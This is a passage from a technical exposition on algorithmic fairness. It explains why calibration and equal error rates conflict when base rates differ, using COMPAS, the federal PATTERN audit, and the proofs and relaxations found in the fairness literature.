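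Training has no similar effect on error rates. In the running example, people without the outcome have an average score of 0.32 in Group 1 and 0.23 in Group 2. If the features can only divide each group into those two sets of people, no other score has a lower loss, so bringing the averages together would make the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues proved that as a score approaches the benchmark, the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome must differ by at least a certain amount. That amount is larger when base rates differ more, and it also depends on how unpredictable the outcome is.

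Liu and colleagues tested the theory by training models on census data about income and on the Broward County records. The scores were fairly close to calibrated for many groupings, including arbitrary combinations of features and even groups that the model had no direct information about. They conclude that people should be satisfied with calibration as a fairness criterion only if they are comfortable with unconstrained machine learning in that setting. A good calibration result is therefore weak evidence that a developer tried to be fair.

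The theorem is useful only when the extra loss is small. The loss can be large if the model is too simple to come near the benchmark, or if group membership helps to predict the outcome but can't be inferred from the features.

### COMPAS scores for women and men

COMPAS came close to sufficiency by race in Broward County, but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, plotted the rate of reoffending against the score for men and women separately. Among defendants who scored 7, fewer than 50 percent of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Across the scale, women reoffended roughly as often as men who scored about two points lower. An auditor who compared only Black and white defendants would have missed this difference.

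The score does not account for sex, although women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A hypothetical example shows why the resulting error is larger for women. Suppose that 62 percent of men and 48 percent of women with a certain record reoffend, and that four in five people with that record are men. A model that ignores sex is most accurate when it gives everyone in this group a score of about 0.59, which is 3 percentage points too low for the men and 11 too high for the women.

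The usual remedy is to recalibrate the score separately for each group. The developer takes a fresh sample and replaces each score with the outcome rate among the group's members who received it, usually after fitting a smooth or steadily rising curve to reduce noise. A COMPAS score of 7 would then become a lower probability for a woman than for a man. The ranking within each group stays mostly the same, but a shared threshold now treats women and men with the same estimated risk alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a court could then detain fewer people, especially women, with no loss of public safety.

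Recalibration requires enough data to estimate a curve for each group. It also requires officials to use a person's group to calculate their score, which many people regard as discrimination. In the United States, courts apply heightened scrutiny to government decisions that explicitly depend on race or sex. Wisconsin nevertheless uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016) because it made the estimates more accurate. The court didn't decide whether the practice violated equal protection, because the defendant had objected on due process grounds.

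### An official audit of a federal prison tool

American federal prisons also use separate tools for men and women. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Department of Justice to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners and review it every year. The assessment, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. It has one scale for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes. Those labelled minimum or low risk on both scales can earn another five, so a medium or high label on either scale can mean a later release.

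The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) was the latest revalidation of PATTERN listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons as of January 2026. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. PATTERN came into use only in January 2020, so the reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from old records. This helps an audit because the extra credits cannot have changed anyone's outcome. The reviewers counted a return to federal custody or a new arrest within three years as reoffending, excluding most traffic offences, so the figures have the same weakness as all arrest data. The Bureau has begun work on a measure of reconviction.

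Each label on the general scale corresponds to roughly the same reoffending rate for both sexes, except the high label. Among men, 31 percent of those with a low label, 59 percent with a medium label and 78 percent with a high label reoffended, compared with 34, 56 and 70 percent among women. If medium and high labels count as flags, the error rates differ much more. The false positive rate was 29 percent for men and 11 percent for women, and the false negative rate was 30 percent for men and 64 percent for women. Women had a lower base rate than men, 31 percent compared with 47 percent, so the pattern resembles the running example.

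By race and ethnicity, the general scale for men fails both tests. The counts in the review's appendix give the share of men with each label who reoffended, which amounts to a rough calibration curve:

| Label | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
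| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |

More than half of the Native American men with a low label reoffended, about the same share as among Black men with a medium label. The 12 percent for Native American men with a minimum label comes from only 34 people. Each label covers many scores, so the reviewers also compared men with the same score. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, while Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. PATTERN therefore overstates the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and understates that of Native American men.

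The error rates, with medium and high labels again counted as flags, were also far apart:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| False negative rate | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

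The review gives no intervals for these rates, but the published counts are enough to calculate them. The 95 percent interval for the false positive rate is 18 to 20 percent for white men and 39 to 42 percent for Black men. For the positive predictive value, it is 70 to 73 percent for white men and 65 to 67 percent for Black men.

The gap in false positive rates also persists whichever cutoff is used. If only high labels count as flags, the rates are 6 percent for white men and 15 percent for Black men. If every label above minimum counts, they are 69 and 93 percent. The attorney general changed the cutoffs on the general scales in April 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact, but these figures already use the new cutoffs.

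Lowering Black men's scores to match their actual rate of reoffending would also reduce their false positive rate, so the same change would improve the results on both tests. The tests conflict for Native American men, because calibration would require higher scores but their false positive rate is already about as high as that of Black men.

On the scale for violent reoffending, by contrast, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest for violence, so the scale understates Black men's relative risk. The two PATTERN scales therefore need separate audits.

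The National Institute of Justice said its leading concern about the tool was that people from different groups with the same score reoffended at different rates. It gave less weight to unequal error rates, partly because groups with different base rates cannot be equal on every measure.

In November 2025 the two consultants who had carried out the review and a statistician presented a possible repair in *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models* (Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque, 2025). Their method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when race still helps to predict reoffending after the score is known. The penalty uses race but the formula for the score does not, so officials would not need to know a prisoner's race to calculate the score. Because training without further restrictions could reward perverse patterns, such as a lower score for a worse criminal history, the researchers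 require predicted risk to rise with criminal history and fall with participation in programmes. The new model was better calibrated by race, and its overall AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77.

Hester and colleagues also warn that forcing perfect calibration would make the model predict the same base rate for everyone, but this cannot be true when groups have different base rates. In the federal data, 50 percent of Black men and 43 percent of white men reoffended, so a single score for all men would fail their own definition of calibration.

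### More than two outcomes or groups

Some systems choose among several categories, such as levels of urgency in a hospital. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, set out versions of both tests for these cases. Equalized odds then covers every kind of mistake as well as every correct prediction. For each true outcome $j$ and predicted outcome $k$, the rate

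$$P(D=k\mid Y=j,\,A=a)$$

must be the same in every group $a$. Three outcomes produce nine such rates per group, and five groups form ten pairs, so a full audit makes 90 comparisons. Their version of predictive parity requires each prediction to be correct equally often in every group. Full sufficiency asks for more, because it also compares what happened to the people whose predictions were wrong. The conflict between separation and sufficiency remains when there are more than two outcomes.

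Grazioso and colleagues summarize these many comparisons by reporting the largest gap between any two groups. Auditors often use a shortcut instead, testing one category against all the others combined, but this hides mistakes within the combined category. Suppose a model predicts whether students will drop out, stay enrolled or graduate. If it wrongly predicts "still enrolled" for many graduates in one group, a test of dropouts against everyone else won't detect those errors.

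In experiments on two datasets, this shortcut usually understated the disparity, in one case by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the understatement comes from testing only one class. In census data with three classes of income and education, the largest equalized-odds gap between men and women was 0.33. Testing the class with low income and low education against the rest gave a gap of 0.09, but testing each class in turn and keeping the largest result recovered the full 0.33. In student data divided by gender and international status, testing each class in turn still understated the gap. The three tests of the model's predictions gave gaps of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.40, while the full comparison gave 0.61.

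The largest of many gaps between groups is also inflated by chance, especially when some groups are small. PATTERN's reviewers divided people by sex and into five racial and ethnic groups, which left 96 Asian women. Only one of them had a new arrest for violence, and the tool had not flagged her, so the false negative rate for Asian women on the violent scale was 100 percent. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent.

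## Why both tests cannot be passed when base rates differ

The scores in the running example are perfectly calibrated, yet the two groups have very different error rates. A more accurate model could narrow these gaps. But because the groups have different base rates, it could not close them and stay calibrated unless its predictions were perfect.

### The constraint on decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict follows from one equation, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS dispute. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. There are $pn$ people with the outcome, and the system flags a share $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. That makes $pn(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ true positives. Among flagged people, there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ false positives for every true positive, where PPV is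 the positive predictive value. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)n$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

In the running example, the equation gives $1\times0.25\times0.8=0.20$ for Group 1 and $0.429\times0.25\times0.444=0.048$ for Group 2, which are the rates in the audit.

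Suppose two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates. The middle factor is then the same for both groups but the first factor differs, so the groups must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

The two exceptions are a system that never flags anyone with the outcome, which is useless, and a system that never flags anyone without it. For example, a laboratory test that gives no false alarms but misses 40 percent of carriers in every group has a positive predictive value of 1 and equal error rates, whatever the base rates. But if the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, 29 percent of the people who test negative in the first group are carriers, compared with 15 percent in the second. The test therefore fails full predictive parity, which also covers unflagged people.

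Rearranging the equation shows where the conflict comes from:

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPV}}{1-\mathrm{PPV}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The left side is the odds that a flagged person has the outcome. The right side is the odds before anyone saw the flag, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Equalized odds gives both groups the same likelihood ratio, so a flag multiplies their odds by the same amount, and if the groups' odds differed before the flag, they still differ after it. If a flag had doubled the odds of a new arrest for both groups in ProPublica's data, 68 percent of flagged Black defendants would have been arrested again, compared with 56 percent of flagged white defendants.

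Keeping the predictive values equal also has a drawback. Chouldechova calculated what would happen if 59 percent of flagged defendants had a new arrest among both Black and white defendants, and the two groups also had equal false positive rates. The tool would have to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, compared with the 28 percent it actually missed. Chouldechova therefore prefers to let the predictive values differ, at least in some cases.

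ProPublica's base rates are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year dataset. The mistake raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each rate covers only people with the same outcome, but it does affect the predictive values. If the error rates stayed the same, correcting the base rate would lower a positive predictive value of 61 percent to about 52 percent.

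### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores. If a score is calibrated within two groups, and people with the same outcome have the same average score in both, then either the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof starts from the fact that if scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, $p$. In Group 1, 300 people score 0.8, so their scores add up to 240, which is also the number of them who have the outcome. Calibration makes the same true at every score, so a group's scores add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group gives its average score and its base rate.

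Let $x$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average score of people without it. Balance makes $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. A group's overall average is a weighted mix of the two, so

$$p=px+(1-p)y,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(1-x)=(1-p)y.$$

If $x$ is less than 1, dividing gives $y/(1-x)=p/(1-p)$. The left side is the same in both groups, but the right side differs when the base rates differ, so $x$ must equal 1. The original equation then gives $y=0$. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, every person with the outcome must score exactly 1 and every person without it exactly 0.

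The running example satisfies the equation in each group, but only with different averages. In Group 1, $x=0.68$ and $y=0.32$. In Group 2, $x=0.47$ and $y=0.23$.

*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) gives a shorter proof that also makes the result easier to understand. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the groups' average scores differ only because one group contains more people with the outcome. The difference is $(x-y)$ times the gap in base rates. Calibration requires the average scores to differ by the whole gap, so $x-y$ must be 1. If both groups in the running example had Group 1's values of $x$ and $y$, their overall averages would differ by $0.36\times0.2=0.072$, but calibration requires a difference of 0.2.

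This proof uses only one consequence of calibration, that the gap between the groups' average scores equals the gap between their base rates. The same conflict arises for a score that is miscalibrated at every value, as long as its average in each group equals that group's base rate.

McNamara also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the Broward County records, and it reproduced the pattern that ProPublica had criticised in COMPAS:

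| | African-American defendants | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reoffending rate | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| Average predicted risk | 55.2% | 40.7% |
| Average predicted risk of people who did not reoffend | 47.8% | 36.2% |
| Average predicted risk of people who reoffended | 61.5% | 47.4% |

Across all defendants, the average prediction was 55.7 percent for people who reoffended and 41.4 percent for people who did not, a difference of only 14 points. If those two averages had applied to every group, the groups' average predictions would have differed by about 2 points, although their actual reoffending rates differed by 14 points.

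Better training would not avoid the conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues already assume that the system knows the true risk for every combination of features, and they allow those features to reveal a person's group. Their theorem also covers human judgement, since it doesn't restrict how the scores are produced. A judge who sorts defendants by how dangerous they seem is assigning scores, even without writing them down. Chouldechova's equation also applies to human decisions, since it uses only the four counts in the two-by-two table. A court that abandons its algorithm therefore still faces the conflict, but an auditor may no longer have any recorded scores to check.

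The conflict also arises outside crime and race. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a test that estimates the chance of carrying a disease more common in women than in men. Unless it is perfect, the test must overstate or understate the risk for at least one sex, give healthy people of one sex a higher average score than healthy people of the other, or give carriers of one sex a higher average score than carriers of the other.

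### Near misses

No real score meets these conditions exactly, so an auditor needs to know whether a score can come close to meeting all of them. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of the theorem. Suppose that calibration and both kinds of balance hold to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$. Then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or people with the outcome score at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ on average in both groups, where

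$$f(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\;3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\right).$$

With a tolerance of 1 percent, $f$ is about 0.105, so two groups whose base rates differ by 0.2 would need a score that predicts almost perfectly. With a tolerance of 5 percent, $f$ is about 0.32. The base rates in the running example differ by less than that, so the approximate theorem no longer rules anything out.

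A sharper result appears in the appendix to Smola and Smola (2026), *The Pokémon Theorem*. For a score whose average equals the base rate in each group,

$$(p_1-p_2)\bigl[(1-x_1)+y_1\bigr]=p_2(x_1-x_2)+(1-p_2)(y_1-y_2),$$

where the subscripts refer to the two groups. The square bracket measures how far the score is from perfect prediction in Group 1, and the right side is a weighted average of the two gaps in balance. In the running example, the left side is $0.2\times0.64=0.128$, and the right side is $0.3\times0.213+0.7\times0.091$, which is also 0.128. If neither gap in balance were larger than 0.01, the bracket could be no larger than 0.05. People in Group 1 with the outcome would then have to score at least 0.95 on average, whereas they actually average 0.68. Small departures from balance are therefore possible only with a very accurate score or very similar base rates.

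### How accuracy limits the total

A score may fail the two tests by different amounts, and a developer can often reduce one failure by accepting more of the other. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) work out this trade-off exactly in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so it may still overstate risk in one group and understate it in the other.

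Let $G=1$ for members of Group 1 and $G=0$ for members of Group 2. As before, $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome. The identity measures two kinds of gap:

- **Imbalance**, the difference in average score between people in the two groups who have the same outcome: $B_y=E[R\mid Y=y,G=1]-E[R\mid Y=y,G=0]$.
- **Miscalibration**, the difference in outcome rates between people in the two groups who have the same score: $C_s=P(Y=1\mid R=s,G=1)-P(Y=1\mid R=s,G=0)$.

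Each gap has a weight. Let $q_y$ be Group 1's share of the people with outcome $y$, and $r_s$ its share of the people with score $s$. The weights are $v_y=P(Y=y)\,q_y(1-q_y)$ for imbalance and $w_s=P(R=s)\,r_s(1-r_s)$ for miscalibration. A gap therefore counts most where there are many people and the groups are evenly mixed. The identity is

$$v_1B_1+v_0B_0+\sum_s w_sC_s=\mathrm{MSE}\times(q_1-q_0).$$

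MSE is the mean squared error of the score, the average of $(Y-R)^2$. The last factor, $q_1-q_0$, is Group 1's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget.

In the running example, Group 1 contributes 300 of the 480 people with the outcome and 300 of the 720 without it. These shares are 0.625 and 0.4167, and they differ by 0.2083. The mean squared error is 0.16, so the total is $0.16\times0.2083=0.0333$. The score is calibrated in both groups, so all of this total must be imbalance:

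| | Gap in average score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 0.2133 | 0.0938 | 0.0200 |
| People without the outcome | 0.0914 | 0.1458 | 0.0133 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0333** |

The proof divides up the association between group and outcome, measured by their covariance, which is 0.05 in the example. Any association that remains among people with the same score is miscalibration. The rest must appear as an association between group and score. Part of that arises because the outcome is more common in Group 1, and people with the outcome tend to score higher. This part is 0.0167 in the example, and the remaining 0.0333 is imbalance between the groups among people with the same outcome. A more accurate score separates people with and without the outcome more clearly, so the first part grows and the imbalance shrinks.

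Two other ways of scoring the same 1,200 people illustrate the trade-off. With better information, the system could use scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and still be calibrated in each group. Alternatively, it could give everyone the overall base rate, 0.4.

| Scores | Mean squared error | Imbalance, with the outcome | Imbalance, without the outcome | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0 | 0.0333 |
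| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0113 | 0.0075 | 0 | 0.0188 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Giving everyone the same score removes all the imbalance, but it understates risk in Group 1, overstates it in Group 2 and raises the total by half. Better information reduces both kinds of imbalance without making the score less calibrated.

The identity also works for yes-or-no decisions if the auditor gives every flagged person a score equal to the outcome rate among all flagged people, and likewise for unflagged people. In ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants, those rates are 62 percent for flagged people and 32 percent for unflagged people, and the total is 0.0263. Unequal error rates account for 0.0147 of it and unequal predictive values for 0.0116. The second figure is surprisingly large for a tool whose defenders relied on predictive parity. The gaps in predictive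 values are only 4 and 6 points, compared with about 20 points for the error rates, but the identity multiplies the error-rate gaps by 0.30, the difference between the two outcome rates. This weighting comes from the algebra and does not reflect a judgement about which gap does more harm.

The terms also have signs and can cancel, so a large positive gap and a large negative one may add up to the same total as two small positive gaps. An auditor who ignores the signs and adds up the sizes of the weighted gaps will get at least the budget, and possibly much more. Greater accuracy lowers this minimum but may not shrink every gap. The weights can also hide a severe disadvantage for a small minority. If one group makes up 2 percent of the people with a given outcome, $q(1-q)$ is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for an even mix, so even a large gap adds little to the sum. Auditors should therefore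 report the unweighted gaps beside the sum.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets covering income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four kinds of model without using group membership as an input, added features step by step, and adjusted the scores to be calibrated overall. The sum of the gaps stayed close to the predicted total, and the sum fell as the models became more accurate. Since the identity is a theorem, the agreement mainly confirms that auditors can estimate its terms from samples of ordinary size.

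Their second experiment is more informative, because no one could have predicted from the identity alone how existing fairness methods would affect accuracy. They tested methods from two widely used toolkits, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360, and a logistic regression that they penalized for imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other. These methods also tended to make predictions less accurate, which increased the total. As the researchers raised the penalty in the logistic regression, imbalance fell, but miscalibration and the total grew. When they penalized only the imbalance among people with the outcome, the imbalance among people without it also shrank in some datasets, but in COMPAS it changed so much that it reversed direction.

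A fairness method that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can therefore only change how the total is divided among the different kinds of gap. Collecting more informative features can reduce the total, if the recorded outcome is the right one to predict.

### Adding more criteria

Other criteria don't offer an easy compromise. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) considers the ratio of people flagged to people who have the outcome, which measures how harshly a system treats a group as a whole. When base rates differ and the system is neither perfect nor trivial, equalizing this ratio across groups rules out both equalized odds and full predictive parity.

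The ratio equals $(1-\mathrm{FNR})+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p)/p$, so under equalized odds it is higher in the group with the lower base rate. If both error rates were 20 percent in both groups of the running example, the system would flag 1.00 people per outcome in Group 1 and 1.27 in Group 2. Under predictive parity, an informative system flags more people per outcome in the group with the higher base rate. In the running example, the system actually flags 1.00 per outcome in Group 1 and 0.56 in Group 2. COMPAS follows the same pattern. In ProPublica's data, 51.4 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest and the tool flagged 58.8 percent, while 39.3 percent of white defendants had a new arrest and the tool flagged 34.8 percent.

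An auditor can still combine parts of different criteria. The ratio, the positive predictive value and the false negative rate can each be equal across groups at the same time. In the running example, suppose a system flags as many people in each group as have the outcome, and 80 percent of those it flags have it. The false negative rate would then be 20 percent in both groups, but the false positive rate would be 20 percent in Group 1 and 9 percent in Group 2.

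Since some measure will always show a difference, a critic can make any imperfect system look unfair by choosing that measure. Miconi also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing every observed disparity as a mathematical artefact. Chouldechova's equation can be used to estimate how much of a gap the base rates explain. For PATTERN, the federal prison tool, the false positive rate was 19 percent for white men and 41 percent for Black men. If Black men had kept their own base rate but had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as white men, their false positive rate would have been about 25 percent. By this calculation, the difference in base rates explains only about 6 of the 22 percentage points. For COMPAS, it explains about 15 of 21 points. Holding other rates fixed would divide the gaps differently, but the base rates do not explain the whole gap for either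 tool.

Smola and Smola ask whether a longer list of criteria could settle the matter, and prove that no finite list can show that two groups are alike in every respect. Many fairness criteria require some average to be the same in both groups, such as the share of people whom a system flags. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow, $\delta$, in a space that usually has infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion $v_i$ measures the arrow's extent in one direction, and the groups satisfy the criterion if that extent is zero:

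$$\langle v_i,\delta\rangle=0\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

If the groups' data differ at all, the arrow's length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is greater than zero. A new criterion that points along the arrow, $v_{m+1}=\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$, measures that length, so the groups violate it. The same argument applies to error rates if the arrow represents the difference between people with the same outcome. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this argument also holds when base rates are equal.

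Smola and Smola's conclusion that no finite checklist can certify that a model is fair depends on treating any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. A criterion that detects a difference in average height between two groups of loan applicants need not matter to anyone. They also say that the importance of a difference depends on the application. A finite list can also be enough when the data take only a few values. In the running example, the score has two values, so comparing the share of each group who score 0.8 among people with the same outcome is enough to determine whether separation holds. No finite set of thresholds can do this for a score with infinitely many possible values.

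In practice, a short list of criteria can detect most of the difference. Smola and Smola chose criteria along the directions in which the pooled data varied most, then measured how much of the arrow's squared length was left undetected. For Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, two criteria left about 10 percent. Two income datasets needed 12 and 30 criteria to reach that level.

An infinite list of criteria can establish more, but it need not cover everything. Calibration amounts to infinitely many criteria, but they concern only the score and the outcome, so two groups can satisfy them all and still differ in the features behind their scores. Suitable infinite lists can establish separation, sufficiency or demographic parity. For scores, demographic parity means that both groups have the same distribution of scores. When base rates differ, any two of these properties conflict.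 A score that satisfies demographic parity and separation carries no information about the outcome, and one that satisfies separation and sufficiency must allow perfect prediction. No score can satisfy both demographic parity and sufficiency, because if the groups had the same distribution of scores, and each score implied the same probability of the outcome in both groups, their base rates would be equal.

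## Conditions under which the two tests can be reconciled

The impossibility theorems apply when both tests cover the same score or the same decisions, the outcome is yes or no, and the base rates are fixed. The two tests can be compatible if any of these conditions is relaxed, or if an auditor accepts small gaps or a weaker criterion, though usually with some loss of accuracy or equal treatment.

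### Calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates

A calibrated score can produce decisions that satisfy equalized odds. Petersen and colleagues attribute the common belief that it can't to a misreading of the theorems, in which people test calibration on the scores and equalized odds on the decisions. The theorems rule out passing both tests only when both are applied to the scores or both to the decisions.

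*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups, C and D, of 50 people each. In Group C, 40 people have the outcome, and in Group D, 10 do. A system flags all 50 of these people, along with 2 of the 10 other people in Group C and 8 of the 40 others in Group D. In both groups, the false negative rate is zero and the false positive rate is 20 percent. Among flagged people, 40 of 42 have the outcome in Group C (95 percent) and 10 of 18 in Group D (56 percent). If the system gives flagged people a score of 0.95 in Group C and 0.56 in Group D, and gives everyone else a score of 0, the scores are calibrated, and a shared threshold of 0.5 flags the same people.

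The example is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because its scores are not balanced across the groups. People with the outcome have an average score of 0.95 in Group C and 0.56 in Group D. The decisions also fail predictive parity, since the share of flagged people who have the outcome differs between the groups.

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose an official flags everyone whose score is at least $t$. If the score is calibrated, at least a share $t$ of the flagged people in each group must have the outcome, and less than a share $t$ of the unflagged people. Any decisions that meet this condition can come from a calibrated score. The developer only has to give each person the outcome rate among members of their group who received the same decision. If the two groups also have the same error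 rates, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\ge\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-p_L}{p_L}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}>\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{p_H}{1-p_H},$$

where $p_L$ is the lower base rate, $p_H$ the higher one, and TPR the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate. With the running example's base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, people with the outcome must be at least 2.33 times as likely to receive a flag as people without it. More informative features make such rates easier to reach.

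Two groups rarely have the same pair of error rates at any thresholds, so the method of Reich and Vijaykumar relies partly on chance. It starts from the most accurate calibrated score and chooses the pair of error rates with the lowest loss that both groups can share. It then moves people to new scores with set probabilities, changing the scores as little as possible. Two people in the same group with the same original score may therefore get different new scores, and the probabilities for a given original score differ between groups. The new score is also less informative, so an official who could see both scores would have a reason to use the old one.

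*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar drawback when the goal is relaxed to calibration with one error constraint, such as equal false negative rates. A calibrated score can meet only one such constraint, and any method of meeting it does no better than randomizing a share of an existing model's predictions.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. It removed the racial gaps in error rates at the threshold that ProPublica had used, and the new scores were calibrated. They also simulated a lender that approves only people with at least a 91 percent chance of paying. Using an American household survey, they predicted who would pay all their rent, mortgage and utility bills in 2016. They compared people who had studied beyond secondary school with people who had not, and equalized only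 the share of reliable payers whom the lender approved:

| Method | Reliable payers approved, more education | Reliable payers approved, less education | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no constraint | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
| All features, equal approval of reliable payers | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Sensitive features left out | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equal approval raised the lender's loss by about 3 percent, and also calibrating the score did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive features was worse for the lender and for reliable payers in both groups. But that model had only about 800 features instead of more than 2,000, so its poor result may be due as much to having less information overall as to lacking the sensitive features.

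### Allowing small gaps

Few auditors would reject a system because its error rates differed by one percentage point. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated how much room such tolerance creates. In one version, the two error rates and overall accuracy may each differ between groups by up to $\gamma$. If the base rates differ by $d$, and $d$ is at least $2\gamma$, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that remain allowed is

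$$\frac{4\gamma}{d}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{d^2}.$$

For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula allows 75 percent of the possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates. The share is this high because the formula only requires a group's two rates to be within $2\gamma/d$ of each other, which is 50 points here. Half of the allowed pairs describe systems that do worse than chance. Equal accuracy is also a different requirement from predictive parity.

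Bell and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with the positive predictive value and counted the allowed combinations by computer. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50 percent.

To stay within that tolerance, the system in the running example might have to choose at random which people with a score of 0.8 to flag, flagging 140 of the 300 in Group 1 and 95 of the 100 in Group 2.

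| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| False negative rate | 63% | 58% |
| Outcome rate among unflagged people | 41% | 21% |

The first three rates differ by less than 5 points. But the system now misses 63 percent of the people in Group 1 who have the outcome, compared with 20 percent when it flagged everyone who scored 0.8. The false positive rate is still twice as high in Group 1, and the gap among unflagged people means the decisions fail full predictive parity.

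Bell and colleagues recognized that a fixed margin is too lenient when rates are small, so in their experiments they required each group's rates to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They used five datasets covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese bank customers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, and Americans in a census survey. They combined the outcomes in these data with attributes such as sex, race and education to get 32 cases. In each case, they looked for a set of people to flag that met all three limits without lowering the positive predictive value below 70 percent.

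In 15 cases, they found such a set whatever share of people the system had to flag. In another 14, they found one only for some shares, and in three they found none. In those three cases, fewer than a quarter of people had the outcome, and it was more than twice as common in one group as in another.

These results show that suitable sets of people exist, but not that a model could find them. The search used each person's recorded outcome, which a real system would have to predict. Bell and colleagues leave finding such a model to later work.

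Some of the successes also depend on flagging very few people. In the diabetes data, 90 percent of women and 45 percent of men had the outcome, yet solutions existed when the system flagged 5 to 10 percent of patients. It would then miss most sick people of both sexes, so the false negative rates would be close even if it flagged sick men at several times the rate of sick women.

### Weakening calibration

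Philosophers have looked for weaker forms of calibration that keep its appeal but are compatible with equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, compare three, all of which follow from calibration. One is sufficiency. Another is base rate tracking, which Eva proposed in 2022. It requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group:

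$$E[R\mid A=a]-P(Y=1\mid A=a)\ \text{ is the same for every group } a.$$

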